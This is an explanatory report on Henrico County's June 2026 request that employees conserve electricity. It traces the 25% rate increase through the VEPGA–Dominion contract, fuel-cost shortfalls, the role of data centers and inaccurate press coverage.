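# Henrico County's 2026 Request to Save Electricity: Power Rates, Data Centers and the County Budget

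## What Henrico County asked its employees to do

Henrico County, Virginia, is a community of more than 350,000 people just outside Richmond, the state capital. On Friday, June 26, 2026, its manager, John Vithoulkas, emailed county employees asking them to use less electricity at work. The county was about to pay 25% more for its power, an estimated $5 million extra over the coming year. Henrico also hosts a large cluster of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Within days, national news outlets were presenting the email as a consequence of the data centers, although Vithoulkas had not mentioned them.

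### The email

Vithoulkas (2026) sent *Message from the County Manager* to a henrico.gov mailing list named "All Office 365 Mailboxes" and described his audience as thousands of employees in dozens of county facilities. The new electricity rate took effect in all county government and school buildings on July 1, the first day of the county's 2027 fiscal year. If a 25% increase costs $5 million, the county had been paying roughly $20 million a year. Vithoulkas wrote, "We anticipate more rate increases for electricity in the years ahead."

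He then made five requests:

- Turn off the lights when leaving a workspace, including at the end of the day.
- Turn off computers and laptops at the end of each workday.
- Adjust the blinds, in workspaces with windows, to manage heat from the sun.
- Unplug appliances, chargers and other electrical items when nobody is using them.
- Limit the use of space heaters, or stop using them altogether.

The heater is the only item he gave a cost for. He wrote that a typical one can cost the county $150 to $300 a year in electricity.

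All of this was voluntary. Vithoulkas set no target, mentioned no penalty and announced no change to thermostats or opening hours. He granted that the steps might look insignificant, but argued that they would add up across so many people and buildings, and that the county could spend each dollar saved on staff and services. He also said that for 15 years the county had designed its new buildings to use less energy under LEED, a green-building certification program, and that it had put solar panels on the roofs of many others.

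The email closes by praising employees' thrift, both during the Great Recession and now. Vithoulkas reminded longer-serving employees of the cost-saving measures they had taken more than 15 years earlier, and saw the same inventiveness in the departments now looking for ways to cut their expenses by 3%. He did not predict another downturn on that scale or suggest that the electricity bill alone would cause one.

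The county had given similar advice before. Henrico County's *Employee Energy Tips* (2023), a sheet for office staff, recommended turning off the lights and working by daylight or lamps instead. In an undated notice to employees, the county also recommended unplugging idle chargers and small appliances and setting computers to go into standby. It had offered such tips as ordinary good practice, and in June 2026 it linked them to a much larger electricity bill.

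### How the press reported it

Vithoulkas called the increase "an external factor" but gave no cause for it, so his email does not support the explanation in most headlines or any other. The local news site Henrico Citizen (2026) reported on June 30 that county officials had privately attributed at least part of the increase to rising fuel costs and had not tied it to data centers. On the record, the county's communications director, Ben Sheppard, told the site that the email showed "good fiscal stewardship and good environmental stewardship".

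Private remarks from unnamed officials about "at least part" of an increase are thin evidence. Firmer evidence came on July 17 from the Virginia Energy Purchasing Governmental Association (VEPGA), which negotiates an electricity contract for about 170 local governments, school divisions and public authorities, including Henrico. Its chair and vice-chair, Burr and Lord (2026), told members in *July 1, 2026-June 30, 2028 VEPGA Contract Overview* that fuel was the largest component of the increase. They also said that data centers were the main source of the growth in demand that had left the region short of generating capacity, and that this shortage had raised another of the costs behind the contract. Reporters writing in the first days of July did not have this memo, and most of them attributed the increase to data centers.

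Much of the national coverage started from 404 Media's *County With 37 Data Centers Asks Schools to ‘Conserve Electricity’*, which appeared on June 30. The technology news site had obtained the email and quoted it correctly. Its headline mentioned the data centers alongside the request without stating a connection. Newsweek's headline, preserved in Blue Community's repost *‘Turn Off Lights’ for Data Centers* (2026), similarly referred to teachers in a county "packed with data centers". Other outlets stated the connection explicitly. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county asks all employees, including schools, to conserve power* includes "AI-driven electricity price hikes", although the article later gives the utility's own explanation, which is the rising cost of fuel, infrastructure and maintenance. The Washington Examiner's account came closest to what VEPGA later told its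 members. In *Virginia county asks employees to ‘turn off’ lights*, Zimmermann (2026) gave two causes, demand from data centers and fuel costs that the war in Iran had made worse.

Several outlets also got plain facts wrong, and the errors have spread.

The headline of TechRadar's *Virginia county tells schools, businesses to 'conserve electricity'* (2026) includes businesses, but Vithoulkas wrote to county mailboxes, and the article mentions only public sector employees. TechRadar also included Vithoulkas's July 1 appeal to residents to save water, which was a separate request prompted by a drought. The electricity email dates from June, though most of the stories about it appeared in July. The rate changed on July 1, but Tom's Hardware reported that same day that the increase would start "next month".

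McGreevy (2026), in *Virginia county urges power saving measures amid 25% electricity rate hike*, wrote that the manager was "asking" employees to cut back, but the summary line on the same page described him as ordering "strict energy cutbacks".

Fox Business made a more consequential error in the body of that story, where it reported that rates were soaring 25% "across Virginia". The figure is an average for only the accounts that VEPGA negotiates for. VACo's *Localities in Dominion Energy Territory to Experience an Overall Rate Increase* (2026), a notice from the Virginia Association of Counties, puts the overall increase at 24.9% and cautions that the effect on each member depends on the mix of rates it pays. Households faced separate increases, as Burke Connection's *Virginia School Divisions, Municipalities Face 25% Electric Bill Spike* (2026) made clear. According to The Daily Signal's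 *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* (2026), state regulators had approved an increase of $11.24 a month for the average residential customer in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027, and a fuel surcharge of about $8 a month was added in July. Henrico's residents also help pay for the county's larger increase through their taxes.

(The Burke Connection article has a slip of its own. It credits VACo with the view that the increase reflects demand for data center infrastructure. The notice that VACo posted contains nothing about data centers.)

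Boing Boing's *County with 37 data centers tells schools to turn off lights* attributes the county's request to a local grid struggling to meet demand, but Vithoulkas wrote only about cost. His list also fits a concern about cost better than a power shortage. A grid that is short of power needs customers to cut back during the few hours when demand is highest, and switching off lights and laptops overnight does little to reduce demand on a hot afternoon.

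The outlets also gave different counts of data centers. The Henrico Citizen counted at least 16 in the county's eastern corridor, and 404 Media reported 37 in the whole county.

### Kilowatts and kilowatt-hours

This report uses two units that people often confuse. A kilowatt (1,000 watts) measures how fast a device is using electricity at a given moment. A kilowatt-hour is the amount of electricity a device uses if it runs at one kilowatt for one hour. A space heater on its high setting typically draws about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, it uses 3 kilowatt-hours in two hours and 12 in an eight-hour workday.

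Utilities often use a household that consumes 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month as their example. (News reports sometimes wrongly shorten this to "1,000 kilowatts a month".) At the start of 2026, such a household in Henrico paid $171.51 a month including local taxes, according to the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion (2026). That is about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The megawatt, which is 1,000 kilowatts, is a convenient unit for data centers and power plants. A facility that draws one megawatt around the clock uses 720,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, as much as 720 of those households.

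### What makes up the price

An electricity bill combines several charges that rise and fall for different reasons, so a single figure such as 25% may not show how differently those charges changed.

The base rate covers the utility's plants and wires, the cost of running them, overhead and profit. The fuel charge covers the fuel the utility burns and the electricity it buys from others. Saller (2026), in *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion*, explains that the utility resets this charge every year by comparing what it spent on fuel and purchased power with what it collected from customers. The utility passes fuel costs on without profit, so Burr and Lord treated them as something VEPGA could not bargain down, though it could negotiate over when its members would pay.

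When fuel costs more than the utility expected, the money it has spent but not yet collected becomes a deferred fuel cost, which customers pay later. In the first half of 2026, the fuel charge on 1,000 kilowatt-hours was $29.68, or about one dollar in six of the $171.51 total. Customers paid another $2.91 toward costs deferred from the jump in fuel prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A household could therefore use as much electricity as the month before and still pay more because of an earlier cold winter or a war that had raised fuel prices.

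A rider is a separate charge that recovers one specific cost. VEPGA's members expect a new rider in 2027, when Virginia rejoins the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of states that makes power plants pay for the carbon dioxide they emit.

Large customers such as schools and office buildings can also face a demand charge, which most households don't pay. The utility charges a price per kilowatt for the customer's highest rate of use during the billing period, regardless of the total amount used. Suppose two buildings each use 36,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. One runs steadily at 50 kilowatts. The other runs at 200 kilowatts for 180 working hours and shuts down the rest of the time. At a hypothetical price of $10 per kilowatt, the first building owes a demand charge of $500 and the second owes $2,000. Utilities charge for the peak because they have to build and maintain enough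 equipment to serve it, even if the customer reaches it only briefly.

The demand charge can limit what employees save. Someone who turns off the lights at six o'clock reduces the building's kilowatt-hours, but if the building reached its peak at two in the afternoon, the demand charge does not change. VEPGA accounts can also have a contract minimum demand, which is the lowest demand the utility will bill for. Burr and Lord recorded complaints from members that the utility had installed larger transformers than they needed, which made their minimums too high. Such a customer can cut its peak without lowering its demand charge.

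### Who does what

Dominion Energy Virginia (Virginia Electric and Power Company in legal documents) is the electric utility for Henrico County and most of eastern and northern Virginia. It runs power plants and the lines that deliver electricity, buys some power from others, and bills customers.

PJM operates the power grid and the wholesale electricity markets in Virginia, 12 other states and Washington, D.C. Those markets sell both electricity and capacity, which is the ability to supply power at peak times. Buyers pay for capacity separately because enough plants must be kept ready even when not all of them are needed. PJM does not bill Henrico County, but its prices affect what the county pays Dominion. The cost of the electricity Dominion buys goes into the fuel charge, while in the VEPGA contract the cost of purchased capacity goes into the base rate. A shortage of power plants anywhere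 in PJM's territory can therefore raise a Henrico school's electric bill, even if no new data center opens nearby.

The third body is the State Corporation Commission (SCC), Virginia's utility regulator. It sets Dominion's rates for households and businesses, which the industry calls jurisdictional customers because the SCC has authority over their rates. Dominion must file a case to change its base rates, and the commission's experts spend four to five months reviewing its figures. The increase of $11.24 a month for the average household came from one of these cases, which the SCC decided in November 2025. The Henrico Citizen mentioned that decision in its report on the email because the SCC had linked the increase to growing demand from data centers and had ordered Dominion to shift more of the cost of generation to data centers and other large customers.

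The SCC does not set rates for local governments that buy electricity through VEPGA, because they are non-jurisdictional customers. Its rate decisions therefore do not explain the county's 25% figure. Henrico's price comes from a contract that VEPGA and Dominion were still finishing when Vithoulkas sent his email.

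## The contract that set the 25 percent increase

Henrico's price comes from a contract that runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2028. VEPGA negotiated a smaller increase in base rates than Dominion had asked for. But fuel makes up about 69% of the first-year increase, and VEPGA could only postpone part of that cost. Members will start paying the postponed part in July 2027, when their rates rise by at least another 12%.

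### Why the SCC does not set these rates

The exemption for local governments comes from the Code of Virginia's *§ 56-232. Public utility and schedules defined*, which defines the "schedules" of rates that fall under the state's rules for utility pricing and leaves out a utility's contracts with municipal corporations or with the state or federal government. The clause does not name counties, but VACo's *New contract with Dominion Energy to purchase electricity will save counties money*, a notice about the contract that began in 2019, shows that the exemption covers them in practice.

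A county therefore has to agree on a price with the utility that serves it, and a small town would have little bargaining power on its own. Burke Connection reported that VACo and the Virginia Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, created VEPGA to pool their members' bargaining power. Formed in 2002, VEPGA is a joint powers association, through which separate governments act together. Its Richmond-area members include the city and Chesterfield, Hanover and Goochland counties, according to the Henrico Citizen, so Henrico's neighbors buy electricity under the same contract.

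VEPGA's negotiators in 2026 were Burr, Lord, a consultant and two lawyers. Burr and Lord also work for members that pay the rates. VACo lists Burr as Arlington County's energy manager and Lord as energy management coordinator for Fairfax County's public schools.

The two sides negotiate a revenue requirement, the total Dominion may collect from all VEPGA accounts in a year. Dominion then turns that total into prices on each rate schedule, the price list for a particular kind of account. An SCC case deals with similar issues but has many more participants. The order in Dominion's last base rate case (Virginia SCC, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the U.S. Department of Defense among them. In the VEPGA talks, five people had to find the weak points in Dominion's figures by themselves.

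Their record is mixed evidence of bargaining strength. In 2019 Dominion first asked VEPGA for an extra $27.75 million over three years, and VACo reported that the final contract cost about $32.55 million less than the original offer. If both figures cover the same costs, members paid slightly less than before. But a saving measured against the seller's opening offer depends on how high that offer was. In 2026 Dominion opened by asking for a base rate increase of $65.4 million a year, about seven times the $9.25 million a year it had sought in 2019.

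### From 32% to 24.9%

The talks started late. Dominion's rate case at the SCC ran until November 2025, and VEPGA did not receive a proposal or the calculations behind it until late January 2026. The existing contract was due to expire on June 30.

The negotiators met with Dominion on February 5 to hear the proposal, then warned members that rates could rise by up to 32%. They spent the rest of February and March checking Dominion's calculations. In the spring, VACo's *Dominion Energy Rates for Localities to Increase by Up to 30 Percent* (2026) gave counties a slightly lower maximum.

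VEPGA's board authorized a counteroffer at its annual meeting in mid-April. Its negotiators sent Dominion their position on the terms of service later that month and their position on money on May 5. On May 13, after a full day of talks, the two sides agreed in principle on both. Dominion supplied draft rates in late May, and the two sides exchanged corrections through June.

Members learned the result in mid-June. Burr and Lord date the email announcing a 24.9% overall increase to June 18, while VACo dates the report to members to June 16. Either way, Vithoulkas had the figure for little more than a week before he wrote to Henrico's employees on June 26.

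At that point VEPGA and Dominion still had not signed a new contract. On June 30, the last day of the old one, they agreed to apply the new rates on an interim basis from July 1. They signed the new contract on July 15. The delay had a precedent, since the 2019 contract took effect on August 1 of that year and the parties finished its wording in late October.

The timing of the negotiations made budgeting difficult. Burr and Lord acknowledged that the negotiations do not coincide with the months when members write their budgets. A county whose fiscal year began on July 1 had only a maximum to plan with until two weeks before that date.

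### What the first-year increase consists of

In the contract's first year, members will pay $134 million more, of which $92 million (about 69%) is for fuel and $42 million is for base rates.

Burr and Lord do not give the total that members were paying before, but if $134 million is a 24.9% increase, the old total was about $538 million a year. Dominion's opening requests support this estimate. The company asked for $65.4 million in base rates and $105.7 million for fuel. Together these come to $171.1 million, or 31.8% of $538 million, which matches the 32% in the February warning.

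By the same estimate, fuel accounts for about 17 of the 24.9 percentage points and base rates for about 8. Dominion described its January fuel request as a 111% increase, which implies that members had been paying roughly $95 million a year for fuel. An extra $92 million nearly doubles that. If Henrico's accounts resemble the average, about $3.4 million of its extra $5 million is for fuel and $1.6 million is for everything else.

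The base rate increase is where VEPGA's bargaining shows most clearly. Dominion came down from $65.4 million a year to $42 million, which saves members $23.4 million a year, or $46.8 million over the two years. (Burr and Lord give the saving as $46 million.)

During the talks, Dominion also asked for $12 million to cover the capacity it buys from others, which had become more expensive across the PJM region. VEPGA accepted the full charge but got it moved to the second year.

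By May, in contrast, Dominion's unrecovered fuel costs had grown well beyond its January forecast, mainly because of severe cold in January. Dominion agreed to limit the first-year increase to $92 million and to postpone more than $54 million until the second year. Together, these total at least $146 million, about $40 million more than Dominion requested in January. Although $92 million is less than the original request, the agreement did not make fuel cheaper for members, because it only postponed the rest of the cost.

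The table shows what happened to each request. The fuel figures use the lower of two amounts Burr and Lord give for the postponed cost.

| Cost | Sought by Dominion | Added in July 2026 | Postponed to July 2027 | Bargained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, excluding the added capacity cost | $65.4 million a year | $42 million | None | $23.4 million a year |
| Purchased capacity | $12 million | None | $12 million | None |
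| Fuel | About $146 million | $92 million | $54 million | None |
| Total | About $223 million | $134 million | $66 million | $23.4 million |

If Dominion had collected all of this in the first year, rates would have risen by about 42%. VEPGA reduced the increase to 24.9%, but members will pay almost three-quarters of the difference a year later. The lasting saving is the $23.4 million a year in base rates.

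The postponement of base rates delayed only the $12 million for capacity. Burr and Lord make it sound larger by crediting the team with "delaying, for one year, over half of the $96 million increase". The $96 million is the sum of $42 million in the first year and $54 million in the second, so more than half of it falls in the second year, but $42 million of that second-year amount is the first-year increase continuing.

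### The increase in July 2027

VEPGA has told its members to expect a further increase of at least 12% on July 1, 2027. A 12% increase would bring rates to about 40% above their June 2026 level (1.249 × 1.12 ≈ 1.40). A $20 million bill, about what Henrico had been paying, would rise to $25 million in the first year and $28 million in the second.

The second-year costs that Burr and Lord list do not quite produce that result. The costs are the $12 million for capacity plus the postponed fuel, which Burr and Lord put at "over $54 million" in one passage and "at least $56 million" in another. The total of $66 million to $68 million is only about 10% of the roughly $672 million a year that members will be paying once the first increase is in place.

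However, the same costs are between 12% and 13% of the old total of $538 million. VEPGA may therefore have calculated both percentages from the rates in force before July 2026. If so, they should be added, and the combined increase is about 37%. The difference between 37% and 40% is about $600,000 a year for Henrico. Neither Burr and Lord nor VACo states which starting point VEPGA used.

The minimum could prove too low for other reasons. VACo called it "likely optimistic" because it covers only the costs the negotiators knew about and assumes that fuel costs and riders will not rise further. It also leaves out the new rider for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Burr and Lord warned that the $56 million could grow if Dominion spends more on fuel than expected. VEPGA had already announced at least one more increase when Vithoulkas told employees that he anticipated more.

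The costs were postponed on instructions from VEPGA's board, which wanted to soften the first year. Dominion will charge no interest on the postponed fuel costs. At an illustrative rate of 5%, a year's interest on $54 million would cost members $2.7 million, so the concession is useful but small compared with the $134 million increase.

Dominion's household customers got a different arrangement for the same kind of debt. Locke (2026) reported in *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs* that the SCC approved a bond plan at the end of September. Under this method, known as securitization, the utility borrows the money and customers repay it with interest over several years. According to WVTF's *Dominion ratepayers on the hook again as give turns into take* (2026), collecting a $922 million fuel shortfall within a year would have cost the average residential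 customer about $252. The SCC estimated that with the bonds, that customer would pay a total of $258 over seven years, or about $265 over ten.

VEPGA has resisted this kind of borrowing before. In a 2023 fuel case at the SCC, Dominion Energy noted that VEPGA was the only party that had expressly opposed it, and added that fuel rates for VEPGA's customers "are set by contract". Burr and Lord describe their members' approach as paying as they go. This avoids years of interest but concentrates the cost in a shorter period, which is one reason a county's bill can jump by 25% while households see a series of smaller increases.

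### Why some accounts rise more than others

The 25% increase is an average. The contract raised some rate schedules more than others, although the Henrico Citizen reported that every member would face the same increase.

Streetlighting rates rose by more than the average. Dominion estimates a cost of service for each schedule, meaning what it spends to supply that type of account, and streetlighting rates had been below that cost. When rates on one schedule are too low, rates on the others must cover the shortfall, so a school's account can subsidize a streetlight's. VEPGA and Dominion had agreed in principle during their previous negotiations to narrow these gaps gradually. Burr and Lord wrote that streetlighting rates remain below the full cost of service even after the 2026 increase.

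Each customer's increase depends on its mix of accounts. Suppose, using invented percentages, that rates for buildings rise 24% and rates for streetlights rise 35%. A school division that spends nothing on streetlights would pay 24% more, while a town that spends a fifth of its electricity budget on them would pay about 26% more. Vithoulkas's 25% matches the VEPGA average, and Henrico's true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

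The contract also gives members a way to cut their bills without using less electricity. Within six months of July 1, Dominion must send rate comparisons to members who would save money by moving an account to another VEPGA schedule, within limits set out in the agreement. Cooking with gas in a school kitchen also no longer disqualifies an account from Schedule 110, one of the contract's rate schedules. This small change may help some schools directly.

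Other terms affect how much a member gains from using less electricity. Dominion tried to change the provisions on contract minimum demand, and VEPGA refused. Members who believe Dominion is about to install an oversized transformer can now record an objection, but it counts only if they do so before signing off on the work. If their demand later proves lower than planned, they can ask Dominion to investigate, and the company must reduce the minimum if the mistake was its own.

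Henrico has solar panels on many of its roofs, so it also has an interest in the rules on net metering, which credits customers for power they send back to the grid. Dominion's new "Net Energy Metering 2.0" provisions will not apply to VEPGA members before July 2028.

### Comparing the contract with household and business rates

The contract is better compared with what the same schools and offices would pay at the rates the SCC sets for businesses than with Dominion's opening offer, which Dominion chose and may have expected to compromise on. The previous contract allowed VEPGA to ask Dominion to calculate the cost at business rates. Burr and Lord found the calculation useful in negotiations but cautioned that the result depends heavily on the date.

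VEPGA's base rates changed on July 1 in 2025 and 2026 and will change again on July 1, 2027. The SCC's changes take effect in January. One took effect on January 1, 2026, another follows on January 1, 2027, and Dominion will ask for a third to start on January 1, 2028. Because of this timing, the contract would have looked cheap in the spring of 2026, when SCC rates had just risen and VEPGA rates were about to. By August it would have looked more expensive, although the underlying arrangement had not changed.

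Fuel charges distort the comparison further because VEPGA's members will pay over two years for a shortfall that households will repay over a much longer period. The members' fuel charges will therefore look high for as long as the contract lasts.

Base rates are easier to compare, at least roughly. The SCC's 2026 increase added $11.24 a month, or 7.5%, to a typical household bill, which the SCC put at $149.92 in July 2025. VEPGA's first-year base rate increase is about 7.8% of what its members had been paying. The customers and starting dates differ, so the similar percentages don't show whether either group got a better deal. But they suggest that the gap between the county's 25% and the smaller increases on household bills comes mostly from fuel and from how quickly each group pays for it.

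Burr and Lord promised more information on how the two sets of rates compare. The contract also requires Dominion to compare VEPGA's base rates with the SCC rates in force on January 1, 2028, and to deliver the results by February 15, 2028, about four and a half months before the contract expires. The comparison will come too late to change the current prices but should help in negotiating the next ones.

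### What happens if NextEra buys Dominion

Two days after VEPGA and Dominion reached their agreement in principle, Dominion's parent company agreed to merge with NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, in a deal worth about $67 billion. The companies filed for the SCC's approval on July 15, the same day VEPGA signed its contract. The filing proposed no change to existing rates, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Dominion and NextEra File Joint Petition for Virginia SCC Approval of Merger* (2026).

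VEPGA secured two terms in case the merger goes ahead. If the SCC's merger case produces a benefit or a cost for the customers it regulates, the same benefit or cost will apply to VEPGA's members. If the merger leaves either side unable to carry out the contract, the two sides must meet to negotiate reasonable amendments.

The first term could be worth a lot of money. The companies originally offered Virginia customers about $1.78 billion in bill credits over 24 months, enough to take $10 a month off a typical household's bill. By November they had extended the household credit to four years, according to All Virginia News' *Packed SCC hearing draws public comment on proposed $67B Dominion–NextEra merger* (2026). The $10 credit works out to one cent per kilowatt-hour for a household that uses 1,000 a month. What equal treatment would mean for a high school is less clear, because Burr and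 Lord do not explain how Dominion would convert the credit for larger accounts.

The protection also exposes members to any rate increase the SCC approves as part of the merger. The companies have promised that customers will pay none of the merger's costs.

As of December 2, 2026, the SCC had finished its hearings and had until January 11, 2027 to rule, according to The Connection's *State Regulators Weigh Dominion-NextEra Deal* (2026). Even if the SCC approves the merger, the companies do not expect to complete it before the second half of 2027. Any credits would therefore reach Henrico after the second rate increase has begun, and a four-year program would run well past June 30, 2028, when the contract ends. VEPGA may have to bargain for the remaining years of credits in its next contract.

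## Why fuel costs make up most of the increase

Fuel accounts for $92 million of the $134 million increase in the contract's first year. Some of that money will buy fuel for the coming year, and some will repay Dominion for fuel it has already burned. Dominion had spent more than it collected mainly because of natural gas prices and a very cold January. Data centers probably raised the cost too, because Dominion has had to buy more electricity from other companies to keep up with demand. The published evidence does not show how much they added.

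### How the fuel charge works

For households and businesses, the fuel charge follows a yearly cycle:

1. In the spring, Dominion forecasts what it will spend in the 12 months starting July 1.
2. It divides that total by the kilowatt-hours it expects to sell and asks the SCC to approve the resulting price.
3. Customers pay that price during the year, whatever Dominion actually spends.
4. The next spring, Dominion compares its spending with what it collected and adds any shortfall to the new charge.

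A surplus lowers the charge in the same way. Under the Code of Virginia, the SCC can also reduce the charge if a utility is collecting over 5% too much. *Dominion's 2025 Rate Case Issue Alert* (2025), from the advocacy group Clean Virginia, noted that customers had been receiving temporary credits because Dominion had predicted higher fuel prices than it paid. Bills went up when the credits expired.

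Dominion has badly underestimated its fuel costs in three of the last five years. In the spring of 2025 it expected to spend $3.5 billion on fuel over the following year, according to WVTF, but it spent $4.4 billion.

Customers bear all of this risk. In *Fuel Cost-Sharing Could Have Delivered Savings For Virginia Utility Customers*, Daniel, Salonga and colleagues at the energy research group RMI estimated that Virginians could have saved $20 million between 2020 and 2024 if the utility had absorbed part of any excess fuel costs. That is little compared with a one-year shortfall of $900 million, though sharing the cost might also make a utility buy fuel more carefully.

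Household rates show how much of an increase can come from old costs. Before July 2026, the fuel charge on 1,000 kilowatt-hours was $29.68. Bacon's Rebellion reported from Dominion's filing that it would rise to $51.47 if the company collected everything within a year, or to $37.65 if it set the latest shortfall aside to collect later. The shortfall therefore accounted for $13.82 of the possible $21.79 increase, or nearly two-thirds. (The $252 a year that WVTF gave as the cost of the shortfall seems to include the whole increase. The shortfall alone comes to about $166 a year, and WVTF's totals for the bond plan may include other fuel costs too.)

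### The same cycle in VEPGA's contract

VEPGA's members also pay for fuel based on a forecast that is corrected later, but they negotiate when the correction takes effect. The table uses figures from Burr and Lord to show how each stage of the 2026 talks would have affected members' yearly fuel payments.

| Stage | Change | Yearly fuel payments by members |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | | About $95 million |
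| Dominion's January request | Plus $105.7 million | About $201 million |
| Full amount owed by May | Plus at least $146 million | About $241 million |
| Agreed for July 2026 to June 2027 | Plus $92 million | About $187 million |

If Dominion had collected everything at once, fuel payments would have been about two and a half times as high as before, instead of about twice as high.

Henrico pays roughly 3.7% of VEPGA's total bill. If its accounts resemble the average, the county's fuel payments will rise from about $3.5 million to $7 million a year, and it will owe another $2 million in postponed costs the following year.

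Burr and Lord do not say how much of the $92 million is for future fuel and how much is for past shortfalls. The split affects bills after the contract ends in 2028, because higher fuel prices could continue indefinitely, while members repay a shortfall only once. If the split is similar to the one for households, a large part of the increase should eventually disappear from the county's bill, unless another bad year creates a new shortfall.

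### Why Dominion spent more than it expected

Dominion's fuel costs closely follow the price of natural gas. Burr and Lord wrote that virtually all forecasts in January 2025 showed gas prices staying roughly level that year and rising slightly in 2026. Prices rose more than expected in 2025, then jumped in January 2026.

Dominion's Greensville plant, its largest and most efficient of the kind, shows how sensitive the utility is to gas prices. In 2021 it generated about 11.5 million megawatt-hours and burned 72.6 billion cubic feet of gas, according to *The Misguided Gas Stampede* (2026), a presentation by IEEFA, a research group that favors renewable energy. The plant needs about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu, the unit in which traders price gas) for each megawatt-hour. Every additional dollar per million Btu therefore adds about $6.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, or $75 million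 over a year like 2021.

Prices sometimes change by more than a dollar. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the benchmark US price averaged $6.45, about $2.60 more than the year before. At Greensville's 2021 output, an increase of that size would cost more than $190 million a year.

Gas makes up enough of a household bill for such changes to be noticeable. Hopkins (2026), of the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, looked at three utilities, including Dominion, that pass fuel costs straight to customers, and found that gas purchases make up about 10% to 17% of the average residential rate. For VEPGA's members, fuel of all kinds had been about 18% of the bill. Nearly doubling that cost is enough to raise the whole bill by 17%.

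The cold made matters worse in January. Dominion told Axios that eight of its ten highest-demand days ever fell within three weeks, and that the period was the longest sustained cold in its territory since the 1940s (*Richmond power bills jump after rate hike and deep freeze*, 2026). Homes need more electricity and more gas for heating in such weather, so power plants have to generate more just as their fuel becomes scarce.

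According to VEPGA's figures, Dominion added $40 million to its fuel request between January and May, mainly because of the cold. That is more than a quarter of the $146 million total. Some of the remaining $105.7 million may also reflect cold weather that Dominion had already anticipated.

The war in Iran is a weaker explanation for this increase. It began on February 28, 2026, after Dominion made its first request, so it cannot explain the $105.7 million. It did raise energy prices in the last four months of the fuel year, and Burr and Lord list it among the causes, but they name the cold as the primary reason for the growth after January. In its application to the SCC, Dominion also attributed most of the increase to rising commodity prices and the January cold, according to Cardinal News. The war could matter more for the next correction, because it may affect fuel prices throughout the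 contract's first year.

None of these events explains the longer trend. Dominion's spending on fuel and purchased power rose from about $1.7 billion in 2020 to $4.4 billion in 2025, according to SCC staff testimony on the household fuel charge, reported in Royal Examiner's *Dominion Asks SCC to Recover an Additional $922 Million for Fuel Costs*. Some of that increase reflects higher prices, but Dominion also had to meet more demand.

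### Whether data centers raise fuel costs

A new customer usually doesn't cover the full cost of the fuel needed to serve it. It pays a fuel charge on every kilowatt-hour it uses, but that charge is an average, and the last few megawatt-hours a utility needs usually cost more than the average.

Suppose a utility's own plants produce 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each, and it buys another 10 at $50. It spends $3,500, or about $32 per megawatt-hour. A data center then opens and uses 10 megawatt-hours. The plants have no spare output, so the utility has to buy the extra electricity, and the added demand raises the market price of all its purchases to $60. It now spends $4,200, or $35 per megawatt-hour. The data center pays $350 for fuel but has raised the utility's costs by $700. The other customers pay the remaining $350, although they use no more electricity than before.

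Demand growth can have the same effect without any purchases, if the utility has to run its older and less efficient plants more often.

The best evidence that this has happened in Virginia comes from Carol Myers, an accounting specialist on the SCC's staff. Myers testified in July 2026 that Dominion's forecasts of purchased power had not fully accounted for rapidly growing electricity use, especially in the part of northern Virginia known as Data Center Alley. Myers thought this had contributed to the company's large recent shortfalls. SCC staff had reviewed Dominion's accounts and have no obvious interest in blaming data centers.

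Others with a greater stake in the debate agree. Grayson Holmes, a lawyer for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, attributed "a good chunk" of the problem to data centers, along with volatile gas prices and extreme weather. Clean Virginia had argued a year earlier that PJM's higher market prices would have been unlikely without the surge in data center demand. But by Clean Virginia's own count, 82% of the fuel increase Dominion requested in 2025 came from volatile prices and an expected rise in fuel costs.

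The effect of data centers may also be hard to separate from that of the weather. Data centers use a lot of electricity around the clock, so they take up much of the cheaper plants' output before a cold snap begins. When millions of homes then turn up their heating, the utility has to buy more of the extra power at the highest prices. The same storm would have cost less in a region with more spare generation.

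Some fuel costs have little to do with demand. In 2025 testimony to the SCC, Glick found that Dominion's Mt. Storm, Clover and Virginia City coal plants had each lost money in at least two of the previous five years. Dominion had also scheduled its coal plants to run instead of letting the market decide whether they should. A plant that runs when cheaper power is available raises the fuel charge with or without data centers. In 2026, Virginia legislators passed a bill to stop Dominion from charging customers for running coal- and oil-fired equipment when doing so is uneconomical.

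The $92 million for fuel does not include the region's higher capacity prices, because VEPGA's contract keeps the cost of capacity in base rates. Dominion proposed in 2025 to move that cost to the fuel charge for customers whose rates the Virginia SCC regulates, according to the SCC's rate order.

Data centers probably raised Henrico's fuel costs, but the evidence does not show what share of the $92 million is due to them. Myers recommended that Dominion analyze the root causes of its growing purchases and high prices in its next fuel case. Dominion said it was willing to do so, but argued that it could not have anticipated the demand caused by the January storm. Its next annual filing, due in spring 2027, could provide the first real estimate of the data centers' share.

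### How the two groups repay the shortfall

Starting in July 2027, VEPGA's members will pay their postponed $54 million or more, without interest. Dominion's household and business customers will repay their shortfall over seven years through bonds.

The SCC approved both parts of that plan in September 2026, as Paullin (2026), in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization*, reported. The regular fuel charge will collect $2.691 billion for the coming year's fuel and $65.8 million left over from 2024–25. The bonds will cover about $922 million from 2025–26. (The $2.691 billion does not mean that Dominion expects its costs to fall sharply from $4.4 billion. The household charge per kilowatt-hour is going up, so the two totals probably cover different groups of customers.)

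According to an SCC report in the 2023 Dominion Energy fuel case, state law creates a property right to customers' repayments, which secures the bonds and helps them earn a high credit rating. Dominion collects the money through a separate charge that customers cannot avoid. Even people who become customers after the shortfall must pay this charge, according to IEEFA's *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026).

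Existing households will get some help repaying the bonds from any data center that connects to Dominion's system and pays SCC rates during the next seven years, even though it was not connected in January 2026. VEPGA's members will repay their shortfall among themselves.

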